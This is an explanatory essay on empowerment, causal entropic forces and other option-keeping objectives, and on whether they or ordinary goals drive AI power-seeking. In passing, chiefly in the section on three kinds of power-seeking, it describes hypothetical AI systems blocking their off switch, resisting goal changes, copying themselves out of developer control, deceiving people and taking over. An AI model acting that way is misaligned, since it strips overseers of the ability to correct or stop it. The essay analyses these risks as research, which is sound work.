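# Empowerment, causal entropic forces and other option-keeping objectives as sources of power-seeking

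## Reliable steering, power and the question between them

A thermostat steers a room toward a chosen temperature by switching the heater on when the room cools and off when it warms. If somebody opens a window, the temperature drops and then recovers. A trading program that turns a little money into a great deal also steers part of the world in a definite direction and recovers from setbacks. But the program can do more every month, because money buys servers, data, labour and further trades, while the thermostat can do no more after ten years than on its first day.

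Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes, and researchers disagree about where it comes from. One possible source is formal objectives that score a situation by how many futures are open from it, or how varied they are, regardless of what those futures contain. These are called option-keeping objectives here, and they include empowerment, causal path entropy and the maximum occupancy principle. Another possible source is ordinary goals, since options are useful even to an agent that doesn't value them for their own sake. Reliable steering toward a target might also be enough by itself to produce power-seeking.

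### A world with two rooms

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny environment that is useful for introducing the vocabulary. An agent starts with three possible moves, all irreversible: enter the left-hand room, enter the right-hand room, or enter a shutdown state. Each room has a doorway, an upper position and a lower position, and the agent can step from the doorway to either position. In the right-hand room, it can then stay where it is or cross to the other position at every step. In the left-hand room, it can stay at the lower position but must move down from the upper one. In the shutdown state, nothing further happens.

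A state describes how things stand, which here means the spot the agent occupies. An action is a move, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The objective scores the results. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, the usual objective assigns a reward to each state and adds up the rewards over time, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The horizon is how far into the future the objective counts results. Only the next step or so matters when γ is close to 0, while the distant future counts almost as much as the present when γ is close to 1.

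An ordinary objective can rank the three moves in any order. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers an agent for which each step is worth 3 in shutdown, 2 in the left-hand room and 1 in the right-hand room. Its best policy is to shut itself down at once.

An agent with a simple option-keeping objective in place of those values would count the different routes it could take over its next three moves. There are eight from the right-hand doorway, five from the left-hand doorway and only one from shutdown. The agent would therefore rank the three in exactly the reverse order of Thorstad's example, without valuing any particular spot. This ranking also depends on the horizon. If the agent counts routes only one move beyond the doorway, each room offers two and it has no reason to prefer the right.

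### Steering without a goal inside

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes what the thermostat and the trading program have in common. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move toward a small set of configurations (the target set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. Flint always applies this definition to the whole system, which for the thermostat means the device, the heater and the house together. The target set contains the states in which the house is at, say, 20 degrees, and the basin contains every state from which the heater can bring it back to that temperature. "Robust convergence" and "reliable steering" are two names for this tendency to move toward the target set despite disturbances.

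One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer, though it may take more or fewer steps. Most physical systems aren't like this. If you move one billiard ball while the others are rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that gets a push settles into a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. Flint also excludes the cap on a bottle of water. It keeps the water in, but a molecule already outside does not come back, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

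The definition describes behaviour and requires neither a mind nor a represented goal. A tree grows toward its full size and can grow a new trunk after being cut at the base, yet no part of it represents the finished tree or steers the rest. A robot that carries a ball to the bottom of a valley does store a goal, and a small change to its memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead. Both are optimizing systems, but they differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb, and Flint treats this robustness as a matter of degree.

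A review posted under *The ground of optimization* objects that the definition is too broad, since it would count bacteria and runaway global warming as optimizing. The reviewer argues that learning sets agents apart: an agent can steer in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. This is a fair objection to the definition as an account of agency, but the breadth is useful for finding the source of power-seeking because it allows steering to be considered on its own.

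Flint also considers a person working to make money. The target states are those with a high bank balance, and Flint notes that there is no upper bound, so the person never finishes. The definition covers both this case and the thermostat, whose target is bounded, so it doesn't settle the dispute over whether robust convergence brings expansion with it.

### Three behaviours under one name

The phrase "power-seeking" covers at least three kinds of behaviour, and arguments tend to slide between them.

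In its mildest sense, power-seeking is a preference for states with more options. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their terms, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states where the agent has more of that ability. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A robot that waits in a corridor instead of entering a dead-end room seeks power in this sense, and nobody would worry about that. Joseph Carlsmith remarks in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term.

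Acquiring resources and resisting shutdown or loss of control are also separate behaviors. The trading program acquires resources, but it may still stop the moment its owner tells it to. A pump controller could block its own off switch to keep pumping, without ever acquiring resources. Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists more behaviors, including interfering with changes to one's goals, copying oneself out of the developer's control, self-improvement, deception and, at the extreme, taking over the world.

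These behaviours are linked, but each link needs an argument. Survival is the easiest case. Tarsney points out that a destroyed agent can only do nothing, which a surviving agent can normally do too, so surviving leaves it with at least as many options. The link to resources is weaker. It holds to the extent that money, energy or computing power are useful for any goal, and Tarsney grants that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

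Thorstad makes the same point against Turner and colleagues. Their theorems concern options, and bear on shutdown because many models represent it as a state with no way out. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. So evidence that an agent keeps its options open is not yet evidence that it will hoard or resist.

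### Where a preference for options can come from

An option-keeping objective can be present in an agent in three ways.

A designer can explicitly program a system to keep its options open. The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross did this and presented the result in a 2013 talk, *Intelligence -- what is it?*. The formula is F = T∇S_τ, where S_τ is the diversity of futures the system can reach up to a time horizon τ. The force F pushes the system, with strength T, in the direction that increases this diversity fastest. Software built on the formula balanced a pole on a moving cart without being given the goal of balancing anything.

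An objective can also reward keeping options open without mentioning options. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the two-room world to be as ready as possible for any task, and measures readiness by the average score the agent could earn per step, in the long run, if each position had a random value between 0 and 1. Shutdown leaves the agent with one position, worth 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle at the better of two positions, which is worth 2/3 on average. The agent therefore scores higher on readiness in the right-hand room because it has more positions to choose from.

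Training may also produce such a motive without anyone intending it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if an agent repeatedly finds that more power goes together with completing its tasks and earning reward, it could come to pursue power as an end rather than a means. The paper draws a parallel with the many influential people who desire power for its own sake. Whether real training has this effect on agents is an empirical question.

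In all three cases the power-seeking is intrinsic, because the agent's own objective or learned motivation rewards power itself. In instrumental power-seeking, the agent has some other final goal, which it values for its own sake, and keeps options only because they help it reach that goal. Take an agent that earns reward only at the upper position in the right-hand room. It first goes right, just as the route-counting agent does, so an observer could not tell the two apart at the starting point. Then it steps up and stays there for good, giving up every other route because it no longer needs them. The route-counting agent has no reason to settle anywhere.

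Instrumental reasons to seek power also depend on the agent's time horizon. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it cannot take over the world in that time, doing so would not help it get the coffee. Even when power would help, an agent may decline to pursue it. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that most agents would pursue power is therefore separate from the claim that power is useful for most goals, and it is harder to establish.

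### Measuring open futures in bits

Counting routes works in a two-room world, but in larger and noisier worlds some futures are much more likely than others. There, the main option-keeping objectives use two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of messages and noise. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) derives both from basic probability.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The formula is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and *p* is the probability of each. When all outcomes are equally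 likely, H is the base-2 logarithm of their number. If the agent in the two-room world were equally likely to take any of its routes, the eight routes on the right would have an entropy of 3 bits, the five on the left about 2.3 bits, and the single route in shutdown zero.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and reports the result to Bob over a telephone line. The mutual information between the toss and what Bob hears is one bit if the line is perfect and zero if it is dead. As *Stripping syntax from complexity* (2016) explains, a noisy line falls in between. If the line swaps heads and tails in one report out of ten, Bob still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty after hearing the report, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the uncertainty about X minus what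 remains of it once Y is known.

Entropy and empowerment can differ, so it matters which one an objective rewards. If an agent is watching a stranger who is about to toss a fair coin, the agent's future has one bit of entropy, but the agent's actions don't affect the result. An objective that rewards entropy alone could count the toss as an open future. The toss would add nothing to the agent's empowerment, which measures how much information its actions can pass to its own later observations.

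### Three views of the source

- Wissner-Gross holds that the urge to keep futures open is more basic than intelligence, and that both intelligence and the pursuit of goals may emerge from it.
- Turner and colleagues, and with reservations Tarsney, hold that power-seeking needs no special drive, because most ordinary goals give an agent reason to prefer situations with more options.
- On the remaining view, reliable steering toward a target does not lead to power-seeking by itself and something further has to supply the drive, such as the evolved survival instinct that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), trace in living things and find missing in machines.

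## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can change what follows

Suppose that Ann sends messages to her later self instead of reporting coin tosses to Bob. She acts, the world responds, and a little later she observes the result. If she could learn a lot about her action from that observation, she had a lot of control over what she observed. If every action would have led to the same observation, she had none. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned this idea into a measure called empowerment in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

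One inspiration for empowerment was the board game Othello, in which players do well to keep as many moves available as they can. Outside board games, counting moves is too crude a measure of control. An agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all have the same result, and actions with unpredictable results give it little control. Empowerment instead counts, roughly, the results that an agent can reliably bring about and tell apart.

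### The definition

The *n*-step empowerment of an agent is

E = max I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions p(aₜⁿ). Here *t* is the present moment and *n* is the horizon in steps. Aₜⁿ stands for the next *n* actions as one sequence, and Sₜ₊ₙ for the agent's sensor reading once it has carried them out. I is the mutual information between the two, in bits. The distribution p(aₜⁿ) gives each possible sequence a probability. The environment comes in through p(sₜ₊ₙ | aₜⁿ), the chance of each sensor reading after each sequence. Information theorists use the word "capacity" for the most information a channel can carry, so empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to its later sensor reading.

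*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, shows that if nothing is left to chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. In the two-room world, an agent that senses its position has 1 bit of empowerment at either doorway, because it can end up in either of two positions, and 0 bits in shutdown. These values are the same at every horizon. The agent that counted routes preferred the right-hand room, but an agent that maximizes empowerment would be indifferent between the rooms, because the extra routes on the right all end in the same two positions.

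The formula takes a maximum because mutual information depends on how the agent happens to act. Someone who always presses a switch upwards sends no information through it, even if it works perfectly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, explain that measuring potential influence means ignoring the agent's actual behaviour, as if its controller had been removed and only an empty shell remained. Empowerment is therefore the most information the agent could send under any probability distribution over its actions.

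That distribution serves only to score the starting state and isn't the agent's policy. On an open grid, an agent that followed it would end up in a random cell, with every cell within reach equally likely. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), whose agent is a person with a robot assistant, write in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the distribution is "not a model of what the human will do".

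*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If the robot maximizes its potential empowerment, as defined above, it climbs to the top, where it could go down by many routes. If it maximizes what the paper calls effective empowerment, the information that its behaviour actually sends, it learns a set of skills that each take it down a different side. Only the first robot, which gathers options rather than using them, has an option-keeping objective in the full sense.

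### From a score to a move

Empowerment assigns a number to a state and does not name an action. The usual way to get behaviour out of it is a short loop:

1. For each available action, predict the next state, or the possible next states and their probabilities.
2. Compute the empowerment of each of those states, and average if there are several.
3. Take the action with the highest result, observe where it leads, and start again.

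An agent that does this moves toward higher empowerment until it reaches a local maximum. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) note in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* that this maximum may be much lower than another one further away. A designer can instead treat empowerment as a reward and let a reinforcement learning algorithm add it up over a longer future. The agent may then pass through states with low empowerment to reach states with more.

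Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, computed such a landscape for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, with a horizon of three steps. Squares near the centre scored high and corners scored low. The score also rose around a waiting passenger, because picking somebody up is one more way to change the state, and around the destination once the passenger was aboard. A taxi driver would want to go to these places too, though the agent had no reward for deliveries. The rise around the destination was partly due to how the simulation was set up. A successful delivery ended the episode and put the taxi back in the centre, so the drop-off action led somewhere that no other action could reach so quickly.

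### A grid, a box and a maze

In the 2005 experiments, an agent on an endless square grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it senses its own position. In *n* steps it can reach any of the 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells at most *n* steps away, so its empowerment is log₂(2*n*² + 2*n* + 1) bits. That is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, for one step, and log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, for five. The 3,125 possible sequences of five actions lead to only 61 cells, so most of them are redundant. Empowerment is the same at every cell, so it gives the agent no reason to move.

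Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one cell. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position, and computed the five-step empowerment around the box.

| | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so empowerment drops slightly near it, to the equivalent of about 58 reachable cells. Sensing this box makes no difference, because the agent cannot change the box's position. A pushable box that the agent can sense raises empowerment nearby, because the agent can bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's, about 220 at the best spot. An empowerment-maximizing agent would therefore avoid the fixed box and go to the pushable one, although boxes aren't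 part of its objective.

In the last case, the agent can push the box but can't sense it, and its empowerment is as uniform across the grid as it was with no box. The agent can rearrange the world as much as before, but the box no longer adds to its empowerment.

In a ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the worst spot to 5.52 bits (46 cells) in the best. Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the others. This is useful because computing the average distance requires a map of the whole maze, while computing empowerment requires only the next few steps. The link is not guaranteed to hold in general. Salge and colleagues point out that something just beyond the horizon could change the situation completely, and in the box world the link breaks down when the agent is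 too far away to reach the box in time.

### A switch that sometimes fails

Counting no longer works when actions have uncertain results. A two-way switch might end up in the position the agent chose nine times out of ten and in the opposite position otherwise. The agent can see the resulting position. Both positions are equally easy to reach, so the best distribution gives each a probability of one half. The switch is equivalent to Ann's noisy telephone line and gives the agent about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a perfect switch.

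So a 10% failure rate removes almost half of the agent's empowerment. The loss is this large because the agent can't tell a failure from a success by looking at the switch. If the switch visibly jammed in the middle whenever it failed, the agent's empowerment would be 0.9 bits. If it landed in the opposite position half the time, empowerment would be zero, even though the switch's final position would vary just as much.

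### Computing the capacity

In noisy worlds, the standard method for computing empowerment is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a guess at the best distribution over action sequences and improves it step by step. It requires the probability of every sensor reading after every action sequence.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each sensor reading is overall, by averaging over the sequences.
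3. For each sequence, measure how much its own readings differ from that average. The measure is d = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)], where p(s) is the average probability of reading *s*.
4. Average the values of *d*, weighted by the current probabilities of the sequences, to estimate the empowerment. Stop if the estimate has settled.
5. Otherwise, multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^*d*, rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and return to step 2.

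In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose evenly among them, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, because the result would nearly always be the same. The algorithm multiplies the probability of the last action by 100 and that of each of the others by 100/99. After rescaling, the last action has probability 1/2 and the other 99 share the remaining half. In the next round the estimate is 1 bit, which is correct for two distinguishable results. Real problems with noise usually take many rounds.

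Empowerment is slow to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly with their length. With five actions to choose from, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. In the version by Jung and colleagues, the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences, because the algorithm compares each sequence's results with those of all the others. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most, extends those from their end points, and prunes again.

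Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the enumeration. They write the mutual information as H(A) − H(A|S′), the uncertainty about the actions minus what remains after seeing the final state S′. The second term is hard to compute because it requires the true probability of each action sequence given the final state. They replace that probability with an estimate from a neural network, the decoder, which learns from experience to predict which actions led from one state to another. The decoder can predict well only if different actions tend to lead to different states. An imperfect decoder can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information and is exact when the decoder is perfect.

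A second network then learns to predict the empowerment of a state directly, so that the agent doesn't have to repeat the calculation at every step. In worlds of at most 400 states, where exact computation was still possible, the estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, and in a two-room layout the exact values explained 90% of the variation in the estimates. The method also worked from raw images in settings too large for an exact check. In one of them, the agent built a wall to stop a flow of lava.

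Learned estimates of empowerment can discourage exploration. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) found in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that unfamiliar states scored badly because the decoder had not yet learned to decode them, which discouraged the agent from exploring places where it might have gained control. Many methods also maximize something other than empowerment as originally defined. Ji and colleagues report that the methods which scale to images and complex bodies maximize effective empowerment, and they know of none that maximizes potential empowerment at that scale. Evidence about large "empowerment-maximizing" systems therefore often concerns agents that use their options rather than keep them.

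### Continuous movement

A robot arm can move by any amount, not just from cell to cell. If it could also measure the result with perfect precision, every tiny difference in force would produce a distinguishable outcome, and the arm's empowerment would be unlimited. Calculations for continuous systems therefore include some noise to represent the limited precision of real motors and sensors. Jung and colleagues found that too little noise gives nearly every state the maximum score, while too much makes the outcomes of different actions hard to tell apart. They had to find the right amount for each task by trial and error.

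With suitable settings, the agent swung a pendulum up from hanging and balanced it upright. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum in one go, so the agent had to swing it back and forth first. Its movements were almost the same as those of a controller explicitly optimized to reach the upright position as fast as possible. The agent also balanced a simulated bicycle from a wide range of starting positions. It managed a handstand with a two-part robot too, but this is weaker evidence because the agent's available actions included a ready-made balancing routine that works only near the handstand.

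Tiomkin and colleagues explain why upright poles score so well. They treat the agent's actions as small nudges and calculate how strongly the later state responds to them. The future state can respond in several independent directions, some more sensitive than others, and the agent has a limited total effort P to spread among them. In natural-logarithm units, each worth about 1.44 bits, the empowerment is

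E = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the responsiveness of direction *i* and σᵢ is the effort that goes into it. The efforts must add up to P. The best allocation spends effort on the most responsive directions first, a procedure known as water-filling. A light push on an upright pendulum decides which way it falls, while the same push on a hanging one soon dies away. High empowerment in such systems means being where small actions have large effects later.

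The approximation holds only for weak actions, but it is fast and still in use. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) builds on it for groups of agents, treating other agents' actions as noise that interferes with each agent's control of its own future.

### The choice of sensor

The unseen box is one case of a general rule that an agent gains no empowerment from influence it cannot observe. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive any effect of this, it adds nothing to your empowerment. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in deterministic worlds, an agent's empowerment over its observations can't exceed its empowerment over the world's states. The two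 are equal only if the sensor can tell apart all the states the agent can reach.

An agent can therefore raise its empowerment either by moving to a place where its actions have more effect or by improving its sensors so that it detects more of the effects its actions already have. If the agent with the invisible pushable box gained a sensor that detected the box, its empowerment would rise by up to 1.86 bits without any change in what it could do to the world.

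A designer also has to decide what counts as the reading. Turning a page with the left hand or the right hand has the same result if the sensor records only which page is open, but not if it records the movement of the hands. This choice also determines which room the agent prefers in the two-room example. If the agent senses the whole path it has taken instead of only its final position, then with a horizon of three steps its empowerment is 3 bits at the right-hand doorway and about 2.3 bits at the left-hand one, so it now prefers the right-hand room.

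Empowerment, measured in bits, does not reflect how much the differences between outcomes matter. An agent that can set ten lamps independently has 10 bits of empowerment over them, while an agent that can only lock or unlock the door of its own cell may have 1 bit if it looks no further than the next step. Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment does guarantee some ability to adapt to a new task, provided that the tasks come from a distribution with no built-in preference among outcomes. If some outcomes matter more than others, a state can have high empowerment and offer no such advantage. In continuous worlds, the guarantee can fail even without such a preference. An empowerment-maximizing agent will therefore pursue control, but not necessarily the kind that money or authority brings.

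### How far ahead

The horizon determines which differences between places can affect the score. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small locked room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, as long as no wall is right next to it. With a longer horizon, the walls affect the score too. In the lamp example, a longer horizon would also count everything the agent could do after leaving its cell, so the door might add more to its empowerment than the lamps do.

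But looking far enough ahead can leave an agent with no preference between places. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent with a long enough horizon can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, in every cell. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A sensor that records every past action also makes empowerment the same everywhere, because each sequence of actions leaves a different record wherever the agent starts.

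An empowerment-maximizing agent's drive to gain power can run out, because more resources add nothing to its score once it can produce every possible reading on its sensor. But the maximum score depends on the sensor as well as the world, so an agent that senses more of the world has more left to gain.

### Plans that react and plans that don't

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning it considers action sequences that the agent fixes in advance and carries out without responding to feedback. A closed-loop version lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it with directed information, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later states. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because the agent can still choose a plan that ignores feedback.

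In a deterministic world, an agent learns nothing from looking that it couldn't have predicted. With noise, an agent that adjusts its actions to what it sees can have the opposite preferences to one that follows a fixed plan. Gregor and colleagues built a grid world in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square patterned like a chessboard. The safe moves are left and right on one colour, and up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap that is hard to leave. Safe moves sometimes fail to move the agent, so an agent following a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on.

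Exact open-loop empowerment, calculated for horizons of one to six steps, was low inside the square and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent that used this measure would stay in the corridor. An agent with the same body in the same world can cross the square safely if it looks before each step. The number of places it can reach grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps, so it would prefer the middle of the square.

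This world was designed to be treacherous, but the gap also appeared in an ordinary noisy grid of four rooms, 25 cells across. Trained agents there could reliably reach the equivalent of about 46 different states with feedback and about 5 without it. These figures depend partly on how well each agent had learned, so they are not exact capacities. Still, they are evidence against the 2013 survey's expectation that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. Almost everything outside a simulation is noisy, so open-loop results are likely to understate what a capable agent could control and may misidentify the places it would seek.

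## Path entropy and maximum occupancy: rewarding variety in the future

Empowerment counts a future difference only if the agent's actions can produce it and its sensors can detect it. Two other option-keeping objectives are less strict. Causal path entropy counts every path that could follow from the present state, even when chance alone selects the path. The maximum occupancy principle counts the variety of the agent's own future actions, and a designer can add the variety of what the world does in response. Both objectives reward variety, which often accompanies control, but increasing variety can also reduce control.

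### From a rubber band to a force on paths

The formula in Wissner-Gross's talk, F = T∇S_τ, comes from his 2013 paper with the mathematician Cameron Freer, *Causal Entropic Forces*. The paper builds on the entropic force, which physicists already knew. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because its long molecules have far more crumpled shapes than straight ones, so random thermal motion tends to crumple them. Physicists write this force as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, ∇ stands for the slope, and S grows with the number of microscopic arrangements (microstates) that fit a large-scale description (a macrostate) such as the band's length.

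This force depends only on how many arrangements are available at the moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer extend it to the future in four steps:

1. Treat a whole path as a microstate. A path is everything the system does from now until the horizon τ.
2. Group the paths by where they start. All the paths that begin in the same present state form one macrostate.
3. Compute the entropy of each group: S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t). This is the entropy formula for coin tosses with paths in place of heads and tails. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability of a path given its starting state, the integral runs over all paths, and k_B is a constant that converts the result into physical units.
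4. Push the system up the slope: F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀. The "causal path temperature" T_c is a free setting that fixes how strong the push is.

The force vanishes in three cases. If the laws of motion are the same at every location, as for a particle in endless empty space, no direction leads to more paths than any other. If τ shrinks to zero, there are no future paths to compare. And if the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, only one path can follow from each state, so the entropy is zero everywhere.

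Deterministic systems show a basic difference between causal path entropy and empowerment. An agent on a perfectly predictable grid has high empowerment because it could choose among many action sequences. Causal path entropy does not represent choices separately, so all the variety has to come from randomness in the system or its surroundings.

In the simulations, the randomness came from a heat bath that gave the forced parts of the system a new random push at short, regular intervals. Between pushes, everything followed deterministic mechanics. The probability of a path is then a product with one factor per interval, and a small change in the starting position affects only the first factor. Working out that change gives

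F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t),

where *j* labels a forced part, f_j(0) is the first random push it receives, and T_r is the temperature of the heat bath. The formula amounts to a recipe. Look at the possible futures, note the direction of the first push in each, give more weight to pushes that open up diverse futures, and move in the average direction. The diversity covers every part of the system, even if the force acts on only one of them.

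### Four simulations

The simplest system was a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force acted in both dimensions and drove the particle to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Ordinary diffusion would also have shifted the particle's average position toward the centre, but would have left its most likely position at the starting point. The box was the designers' main contribution, because the force would be zero in open space.

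The second system was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, wobbling slightly, like a standing person swaying. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole is easy to swing to any other angle. A pole that kept circling would pass through every angle too, but always in the same direction, so its angular momentum would vary less. The objective doesn't specify an upright pole, but the designers chose which part to push and how hard, and computing the push requires the laws of motion of the cart and pole.

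A third simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, a small disc for the tool, and another small disc sat in a tube too narrow for the large one. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the tool into the tube, freed the disc inside, and then pushed the freed disc around. Path entropy covers all three discs, so releasing the trapped one opened up new paths. The designers had supplied both the trapped disc and a tool of the right size to free it.

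The last simulation was a cooperation puzzle with two discs in separate compartments, each under its own independent force. A string with a handle in each compartment could pull a third disc within reach. The two discs lined up, pushed down both handles together and then knocked the third disc around. The designers had chosen the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone, and had started the discs at uneven positions so that success required timing.

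Interesting behaviour appeared only when two conditions held. The energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, had to exceed the typical energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon τ had to be longer than the system's natural time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle under gravity. A designer who picks suitable settings is therefore using some knowledge of the task.

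A commenter in a LessWrong forum thread, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, suspects that the designers supplied even more, by running the simulation, seeing where the discs ended up, and only then labeling them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. That seems a little unfair, since the layouts follow earlier animal experiments. But the commenter also argues that much of the intelligence lies in choosing a quantity whose maximum happens to solve the problem, and this applies to all four systems. Another commenter says the objective is really about having more choices and that "a better word would be power".

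The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up, because real particles don't look ahead. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, answers that physicists often learn by asking how a system would behave under a different rule. The objection matters little for power-seeking, since a programmer can give software the rule whether or not nature follows it. Ball was more doubtful about a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, which advertised software that could earn money trading stocks without being told to. He asked whether it had really made money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulated market. An option-keeping system that made real money without being told to would be striking evidence about power-seeking, but the published results concern only discs, boxes and poles.

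Organized behaviour can also arise without looking ahead. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated agents that wander at random on a grid, sense only the neighbouring cells, and stop while they are touching at least two others. These agents gathered into long chains. The chains spanned the whole grid once the agents filled about 46% of the cells, while agents scattered at random and left in place needed to fill about 59%. The wandering agents all ended up stuck in a cluster, the opposite of keeping options open.

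### Does the force exist?

Two physicists published comments on the paper. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, points out that the paper's main relations had already appeared in a simpler model of his own. Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, raises the much more serious objection that the force should be zero under the paper's own assumptions.

Kappen divides time into small steps. If what happens next depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. With Gaussian noise, the entropy of a step depends only on the size of the noise. In one dimension it is ½ log(2πν) + ½, where ν is the variance. The laws of motion determine the average next state, but not the spread around it. So if the noise is equally strong everywhere, as it was in the simulations, every starting state has the same path entropy, and there is no gradient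 to follow.

This holds even for a pole, although small pushes affect an upright pole much more than a hanging one. The larger effects move the paths further apart but don't add more of them, since each sequence of random pushes produces one path wherever the pole starts. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) independently reaches the same conclusion that if the strength of the noise doesn't depend on the state, the entropy of paths from a given start depends only on that strength.

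Making the time steps infinitely short does not fix the problem with the force, because the path entropy then diverges. One could instead measure the entropy relative to the paths of some reference system. This relative entropy can vary from state to state, and Kappen allows that its slope may be the force in the simulations. But the relative entropy depends on the choice of reference system, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

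Walls might make path entropy depend on position. Far from any wall, a particle that steps left or right at random in a row of cells has four equally likely two-step paths, which gives 2 bits of entropy. In the cell next to the left-hand wall, if the calculation discards every path that hits the wall, only two paths remain (right then left, and right twice), and the entropy falls to 1 bit. The difference in entropy pushes the particle away from the wall. But if the particle bounces, and its state includes its velocity as well as its position, the paths that bounce remain distinct from the others. All four paths still count, so the entropy stays at 2 bits and there is no push away from the wall.

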